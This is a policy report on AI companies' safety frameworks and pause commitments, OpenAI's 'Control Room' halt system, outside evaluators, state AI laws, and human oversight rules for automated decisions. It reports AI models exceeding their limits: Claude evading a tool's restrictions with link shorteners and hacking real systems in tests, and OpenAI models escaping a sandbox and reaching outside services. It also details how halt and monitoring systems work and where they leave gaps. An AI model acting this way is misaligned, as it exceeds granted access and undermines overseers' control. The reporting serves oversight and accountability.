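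Anthropic replied that it understood how its models fail and was not trying to run military operations, just as an engine maker can set an altitude limit without claiming to command the air force. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable. Anthropic's argument is a good defence of the weapons ban, which the company based on Claude's reliability. It works less well for surveillance, where the company objected partly because the law permits too much. Legislators would normally decide what the law should permit, but a company that thinks they have failed to act can still decline to sell its product for surveillance.

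A contract is a poor way to settle either question for the whole military, because the parties can rewrite it in private and it applies to only one supplier's product. A law could impose the same limit on every supplier, and the public could read it. In Europe, too, a company that wanted to refuse a military use would have to rely on its contract, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for defence, as Constantin notes.

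The limits a supplier can set also depend on how badly the buyer needs its product. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, according to Vincent. Anthropic had considerable bargaining power then and still lost the dispute. Now that eight companies have agreements for classified work, the Pentagon can more easily replace any that insists on a ban.

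## What have AI companies promised about controlling their own models?

AI companies have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any they judge too risky. But under their main policies, each company makes that judgment itself and can rewrite its policy. California can fine a company for breaking some of its published commitments, and New York will gain a similar power on January 1, 2027.

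### What six companies' policies require

Most of these promises are in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and says what it will do if a model reaches them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the frameworks, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR found such thresholds at all six companies in the table below. Some frameworks also cover loss of control, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines as an inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

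| Company and document | What the company undertakes | How the document can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | A model whose risks exceed acceptable levels "is not deployed" without further safeguards | "we will update this FGF as our processes and regulatory requirements change" |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 versions | To publish risk reports every three to six months | Anthropic has "continued to refine" it |
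| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | To address models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them | At its launch in 2024, Google expected it "to evolve significantly" |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | "we will pause development and deployment" if Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce | Advances in the science may "remove the need for existing requirements" |
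| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | To stop developing a model if Meta can't reduce a critical risk | Meta needs no outside consent |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | To shut a system down temporarily if running it would make a catastrophe materially more likely | xAI needs no outside consent |

In these passages, no company promises that a person will always be able to stop a model. Microsoft's pledge is probably the firmest, because "will pause" names an action and covers development as well as release. But Microsoft decides whether it has reduced a risk enough, just as OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older, voluntary policy, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders "can approve or reject" its advice.

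If testers found that an unreleased model could hide its plans from the software that reads its reasoning, the companies' frameworks would lead to very different responses. OpenAI's framework puts that ability in the second of three tiers for loss of control, though it calls most of those tiers "exploratory". OpenAI would then assess the remaining risk, and if it found the risk acceptable, it could keep using the model internally or release it. xAI's 2025 framework relied partly on a test of whether models lie under pressure, and a model could lie in almost half the cases and still meet the standard for release. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so the ability to hide plans would not have triggered any response by itself.

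### Google's principles, from 2018 to 2025

Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone video. One principle was that Google's AI would be "subject to appropriate human direction and control". Google also listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, and added that "this list may evolve".

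In February 2025 Google removed the list. In the revised principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and ways to give feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for law.

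"Oversight" is a little weaker than "direction and control", but both versions include the word "appropriate", so neither required anything very definite. Dropping the list of banned uses mattered more. Google could always sell logistics or cybersecurity software to the military, but a ban on weapons would have been hard to reconcile with the company's 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose.

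### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and set the safeguards required for each. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

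Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework". According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

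This argument has some force, because if the most careful company stops and the others don't, the most advanced models will come from companies that take less care. But a promise to pause puts a company at a disadvantage only when rivals keep going, and Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that they would. The 2024 version of its policy also already gave it a narrower remedy, which was to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

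The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Strictly speaking, Anthropic revised the promise, since it is not known to have reached a point where the old rule required a pause, but that distinction wouldn't comfort someone who took a job there because of the rule.

Anthropic's new policy relies mainly on public disclosure. It provides for risk reports, outside reviews of them and a public safety roadmap, and it recommends rules for the whole industry. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version that year.

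### Promises about the model and promises about the company

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train Claude. It asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" their AI systems, and generally to put this kind of safety first when its aims conflict. Claude may disagree or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not resist by lying or sabotage. OpenAI's Model Spec, a comparable document, tells the company's models not to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own.

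These documents describe how a model should behave. Anthropic can promise to train Claude on the constitution, but not that the training will work. It says it puts human oversight first partly because a model may have ended up with mistaken values. The company can, however, promise to publish a risk report on time, because it controls whether that happens.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the government agencies whose sites were involved and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It is debatable whether Claude violated the constitution, since getting around a tool's limits isn't the same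 as resisting shutdown. Even if it did, Anthropic would not have broken a promise about its own conduct.

### How OpenAI's pauses tested its promises

OpenAI paused its work several times in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended staff access to a model built for very long tasks after the model took unwanted actions, then restored limited access with new safeguards. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

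After that incident, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the July models might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI has pledged to "halt further development" at that level until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would be adequate.

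The word "specified" is weak because OpenAI could meet that condition by writing a standard before building the safeguards. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, so a written standard alone shouldn't be enough.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs continued so that OpenAI could test its safeguards. Whether the smaller runs counted as "further development" is debatable, but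 the company did slow down, to its own disadvantage.

OpenAI's third pause stopped the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. These pauses weaken the case Anthropic made in February, because OpenAI stopped some of its most important work without waiting for its rivals. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI used them to repair its own security, so they don't show that a company would stop for a year while competitors caught up.

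### What does the 35-second halt cover?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access, because it can't yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm.

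The halt system is called Control Room. It "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or has the job paused.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
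3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, so an engineer can't keep a frontier research job running by switching off the halt system.

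The promise covers research jobs. The 35-second figure doesn't apply to public services such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI has separate means of shutting down. It also doesn't clearly apply when staff use a new model for everyday work, although the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages.

The 35 seconds also start only when someone, or the monitoring software, decides to stop the job. On September 20 a model in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. If the investigator spent most of that time working out what had happened, a faster switch would have helped little. A deadline for deciding might help more. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety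 Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes such a rule from August, which halts a process if nobody clears an alert within 30 minutes. It is unclear whether the rule applied to the September job.

A halt to "model output" stops the model from issuing new instructions but doesn't undo earlier ones. If the model had already started a program that copies files to another server, that program could keep running. A large group of agents could also do a lot in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect. OpenAI has run 10,000 together on a mathematics problem, and if each took one action every five seconds, they could take 70,000 actions in that time.

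Control Room puts a human on the loop at most, since nobody approves the model's actions in advance and software can trigger a pause by itself. Still, 35 seconds is a far more definite promise than "appropriate oversight". OpenAI was more tentative about safety documentation. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that such documentation "should be required" before a major training run continues, but treats full safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) as an "aspirational north star".

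### What outside evaluators can see

Amodei promised in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company follows its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

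Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff work inside Anthropic and can publish their conclusions without the company's approval. But Anthropic can redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust it on much of the reasoning.

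Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and can lose any authority it has if Anthropic revokes it. The last point is hard to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

Even so, an outsider's questions can turn up things a company has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched roughly 481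 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### What California and New York can enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, which makes some of the company's own commitments legally binding. If OpenAI released a model despite finding its risks unacceptable under the Frontier Governance Framework, the state's attorney general, who alone can sue to enforce the framework, could seek up to $1 million per violation.

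The law requires a framework to address certain subjects, including the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. It doesn't require a promise to pause, or any particular way to stop a model. A company can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of their most ambitious promises separate from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) presents the Frontier Governance Framework as its response to legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework, which contains the line about halting development, includes practices that go further. Anthropic published a compliance framework for California in December 2025 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so dropping the pause commitment two months later seems to have left its legal duties unchanged.

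SB 53 can still apply to some voluntary promises, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If OpenAI knew that its halt system took ten minutes, the 35-second claim might break this rule. Google's general promise of "appropriate human oversight" would be much harder to prove false. The constitution only sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

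Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't qualify on that ground. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

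New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban. New York will therefore be able to punish a company for departing from its own framework, but not for releasing a dangerous model that the framework allows.

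## What must the human do when AI helps decide about a person?

Laws on automated decisions in Europe, Britain and the United States mostly require organisations to give someone the means to oversee the software, or to offer a human review after it has produced a result, rather than to have a person make the decision. In European and British data protection law, the rules on automated decisions stop applying once a person is sufficiently involved, so organisations have a reason to exaggerate that person's role.

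Suppose a woman applies to a public agency for help with her rent. Software compares her income, past claims and payment record with those of earlier applicants, gives her 31 points out of 100 and recommends refusal. An officer looks at the score and clicks "confirm" ten seconds later. He could have opened her file and overruled the software. The agency has a human in the loop even in the strict sense, because the refusal could not go out until he clicked.

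The rules that cover her refusal depend on where she lives, and one set is not yet in force.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What triggers them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed, mostly to December 2027 | The system is on a list of high-risk uses |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | In force since 2018 | A significant decision is "solely" automated |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | A significant decision has "no meaningful human involvement" |
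| US budget office memorandum | In force; agencies had until April 2026 to comply | The AI's output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and many systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Software that does only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt from this category, but not if it profiles people, as the rent software does.

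The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly about the provider, the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. The current text requires providers to design systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The reference to use excludes the argument, which Britain's weapons policy leaves open, that the people who designed and tested a system have already supplied the human involvement.

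The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. Confirming every score without checking it is arguably one such misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the software where that is technically feasible, identify measures for the customer to take, or do both. For example, the company behind the rent software could make officers open the file before they refuse anyone, or it could advise agencies to tell officers to do so.

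The longest clause lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
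- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 mentions automation bias, which few laws do, but it only requires the provider to help people "remain aware" of it. A warning on the screen and a page in the manual might be enough. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often officers accept wrong scores, which would be much better evidence of whether they were overseeing the software. The power to override matters more to the woman than the stop button, because stopping the software would prevent new scores but wouldn't reverse the decision to refuse her.

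Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* argues that overseers most often lack authority, and that an officer doesn't really have it if a manager reviews each override as an exception. That reading goes beyond the wording of the Act, since a manager might also review overrides to find out where the software goes wrong. But an officer who has to explain every override, and never has to explain accepting the software's output, will learn to accept it.

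The rent software would probably satisfy Article 14 if it explained its scores well enough for the officer to interpret them, since he can already disregard them. But if the agency gave him several hundred cases a day, it could hardly argue that it had supported him in overseeing the software. Neither article, however, sets a minimum time for each case. A breach could lead to a fine or an order to fix the system, but it would not automatically lead to a new decision on the woman's claim. Each EU country decides whether regulators can fine its public authorities.

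### The two-person check

Article 14 has a more concrete rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Suppose a football stadium uses cameras to look for banned fans, in a country that permits it. When the system reports a match, the stadium may not act on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is who she claims to be.

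The two people can work for the same organisation, and one of them can be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory passage in the Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The system's logs must identify the people who verified the match, so an inspector could tell from them that two people took part, but not how carefully they checked.

The two-person check has a wide exception, which covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. These are some of the uses where a false match can do the most harm, since it could lead to an arrest or a deportation. Legislators can grant the exception in advance, without anyone having to show that a particular case was urgent. The rest of Article 14 would still apply, so a police force would need someone who could override the system, but one person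 would be enough.

### The new dates

The EU postponed these duties a few days before they were due to apply. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for biometrics, employment and essential services, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems built into regulated products, they apply from August 2, 2028. National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples of these products.

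Under the original Act, most systems already on the market before the deadline have to comply only if someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities have until August 2030. An agency that installed the rent software in 2027 might use it for years before Article 14 applied. Until then, a refused applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on data protection law.

### The "solely automated" threshold in the GDPR

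Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of public money does. Organisations may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

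An organisation could easily avoid Article 22 if any human action counted, so regulators look at what the human did. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote about human reviewers of AI systems. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the regulators' advice that reviewers must check a system's recommendation and must not "routinely" apply it. A decision that someone has "rubber-stamped" can still count as solely automated. Under European guidance that the ICO quoted, the reviewer needs "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" when a person later asks for human intervention.

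The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline and treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

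The Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every consumer loan application. The Court of Justice reasoned that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in the law, because the lender alone would owe the applicant an explanation of a score whose workings only the bureau knew.

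The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. But it doesn't define how strongly someone must rely on a score for the article to apply, so a lender that rejects 70 percent of low scorers and one that rejects 99 percent might be treated differently. The case also concerned a score from an outside company, so an agency that calculates its own scores could try to argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it, although the court read "decision" broadly.

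The woman in the rent case could argue that looking at a score for ten seconds was not a real review, so the software alone refused her. If an outside company supplied the score, she could also argue that the score itself was the decision, because the officer relied on little else. If either argument succeeded, the refusal would be unlawful unless a law authorised the agency to decide this way, since she has no contract with the agency and regulators doubt that people can freely consent when a public authority controls the money.

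She would have a much weaker case if the officer had spent twenty minutes on her file and then refused her. Article 22 would probably not apply, even if his decision was wrong. She may also struggle to find out which happened, because she could receive the same letter either way.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*. Organisations may now let software make most kinds of significant decision by itself if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The main remaining restriction is on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These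 need either the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that calls for the decision.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. A government that wanted to help its own agencies could use that power to declare a brief check sufficient.

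The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets a more demanding standard. It says the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The review must happen every time, before the organisation applies the decision. Spot checks and human work on the system's design don't count. Organisations should record how the human was involved.

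The consultation on that draft closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026). The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice, which the regulator was still preparing in August (Arnold & Porter, *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

The ICO has found that employers misjudge how much humans are involved in their decisions. Its *Meaningful human involvement* examines how employers used recruitment software that gives applicants a "fit" score. Most employers described the software as decision support because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO concluded that in practice they were making solely automated decisions, because managers with too many applications read the high scorers' answers and often ignored everyone else's.

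In one ICO case study, software marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them, though the reds most need someone to look at their answers. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same manager, using the same software, was therefore meaningfully involved in some decisions and not in others.

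The officer in the rent case would fail the ICO's test for the same reason. Instead of making him read the file, the agency could accept that the decision was automated and offer the safeguards, which might serve the woman better than a token check. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement in a decision from the human intervention a person can request about it. Intervention must include a review that could change the result. If the agency wrongly claimed that the officer's click was meaningful, it would probably not tell the woman that she could request this review.

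The same Act requires far less of the intelligence services. Their decisions are exempt from the rules on automation if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An approval clicked through in ten seconds meets that description, and so would an override button that nobody ever pressed.

### The American rules for federal agencies

The US government's main rules are in a memorandum from the White House's budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. It also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on who can get benefits and public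 housing.

Unlike the GDPR's threshold, this one can still be met when a person is involved in the decision. An agency can class AI as high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The rent software would be presumed high-impact, and the officer's click wouldn't change that by itself. The agency could still argue that the score was just one of many factors and so not "a principal basis". An official would have to put that finding in writing, and the agency would have to publish a summary. Publishing it might embarrass the agency if officers confirmed nearly every score in seconds.

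Once the software counts as high-impact, the agency must test it before use, assess its effects, have someone outside the development team review that assessment, and monitor the results. It must also train operators to interpret the software's output and ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", a phrase that sets no minimum for what the officer does with each claim. A person who receives a bad decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate".

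The woman couldn't sue over a breach of these rules, because the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". She would have to use the benefit programme's own appeal process, or argue that the agency had denied her due process under the Constitution. The memorandum might not apply to her claim at all, because it covers federal agencies, and local housing authorities run much of America's rent assistance. It also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, such as a points formula, and AI in national security systems.

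An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the safeguards for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the officer certifies them. The National Archives will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

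Agencies have hardly used waivers. They had until April 3, 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* mentions only one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that the department didn't class as high-impact. Several agencies instead removed systems from the high-impact category. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system.

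Those changes may well have been correct, since a records system doesn't usually decide anything about people. But a system no longer classed as high-impact is exempt from all of the safeguards, and no one has to renew that finding each year as they would a waiver. The Department of Veterans Affairs did fill in the compliance fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining systems, and five departments, including Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services, had published no update at the time of FedScoop's report.

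### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the best evidence of what happens when a duty depends on how much discretion a human keeps. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, ranks or classifies applicants for a job or promotion. Employers may use it only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias in the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

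The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. In the city's example, it selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44 percent, and 412 of 797 white applicants, or 52 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning threshold, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 could publish it and keep using the software, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

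The law applies only to software that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In its rules, the city narrowed that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as a manager's judgment.

Suppose two companies buy the same program. One gives the program's score 40 percent of the weight and the interview and CV 30 percent each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score and the CV 33 percent each and the interview 34 percent, so it doesn't. The second company should need an audit too if its managers in practice reject everyone with a low score before the interview, but an applicant can't see how managers use the scores.

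For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Leaving out the employers with no vacancies covered by the law makes little difference. Consumer Reports' *New Research* counts 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city when a student looked. A later search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

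These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and some may have sent notices by email. Others may have decided that their managers keep enough discretion to put them outside the law. An outsider can't tell these employers apart from ones that ignored their duties, which is the problem the study's title refers to. The study could therefore count only the employers that complied.

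Self-selection may also explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. An employer with a worse result has a strong reason not to publish, because the audit could help a rejected applicant sue. The city's penalties are small by comparison, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. However, each day of use counts as a separate violation, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year.

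The law doesn't guarantee applicants a human decision either. The notice must let them request another selection process, but the law doesn't oblige employers to agree. The students' study reports that employers need to offer an alternative only where another law requires one, for example because of a disability. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes the provision as a right to "opt out".

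Weak enforcement made this worse. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper. The city agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The auditors also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the right agency.

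The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and have them demonstrate their software where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations could reveal a company whose managers reject low scorers without reading further. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) also predicts that the agency will enforce its laws more aggressively in general, with more money and staff.

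Investigators would still have to establish how much weight managers gave a score before they could show that the law applied. The city could remove that step by rewriting its rules to cover any software that scores or ranks applicants to help decide who advances, whatever weight the employer claims to give the result. Some employers would then pay for audits of scores that their managers barely look at. But an applicant who learned that a company had scored her would know an audit should exist, and could complain if she didn't find one.

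## How have military buyers turned the pledges into requirements?

Military buyers have only partly turned human-control pledges into purchase requirements. The Pentagon requires weapon designers to allow for human judgment, but it doesn't require an office buying targeting software to show, before the programme goes ahead, that a person will be able to oversee the software. When auditors surveyed ten Pentagon AI projects in 2025, officials on four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets for responsible AI.

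### From principle to fielding

A pledge has to pass through several offices before it changes what an operator can do. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the first two stages. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In May 2021 it set six "tenets" for putting them into practice, and in 2022 it published a plan with 64 "lines of effort".

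Suppose the army wants a program that combines drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to an artillery officer. The last column of the table shows what a careful buyer could ask for at each stage.

| Stage | Who acts | What it could mean for the targeting program |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The defense secretary | People must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways |
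| Strategy | The Pentagon's AI office | Someone must write guidance on building that ability into software |
| Programme requirement | The office buying the program | No coordinates reach a gun until the officer approves them |
| Test | Testers | Officers in a trial reject 95 of 100 false targets that testers have planted |
| Fielding decision | A senior official | The program stays out of service until it passes |

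An auditor could check the last three rows against documents and trial results. The first two give her little to measure.

The 2021 tenets were supposed to carry the principles down to the third row. One of them, "requirements validation", calls for building responsible AI into all "applicable" requirements. But the 2022 plan assigns the AI office to write guidance and leaves most of the work to the military services and defence agencies. Whether the artillery officer gets an approval button therefore depends largely on the office that buys her software.

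### The missing oversight plan

In June 2026, two Purdue University researchers examined what such an office would have to do under the Pentagon's rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) studies the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. It uses two invented programs, a targeting system with a human in the loop, much like the army's program above, and an ordinary flight planner that works out fuel-efficient routes. Lugo and Davis included the flight planner to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the rules.

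They took both programmes through the pathway's planning phase, when an office writes its strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. For each of five concerns, they looked for instructions the office could act on. They scored the guidance "explicit" if it contained a direct order, a named role, a trigger for a decision or specific required content. "Partial" meant the guidance was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" meant there was none.

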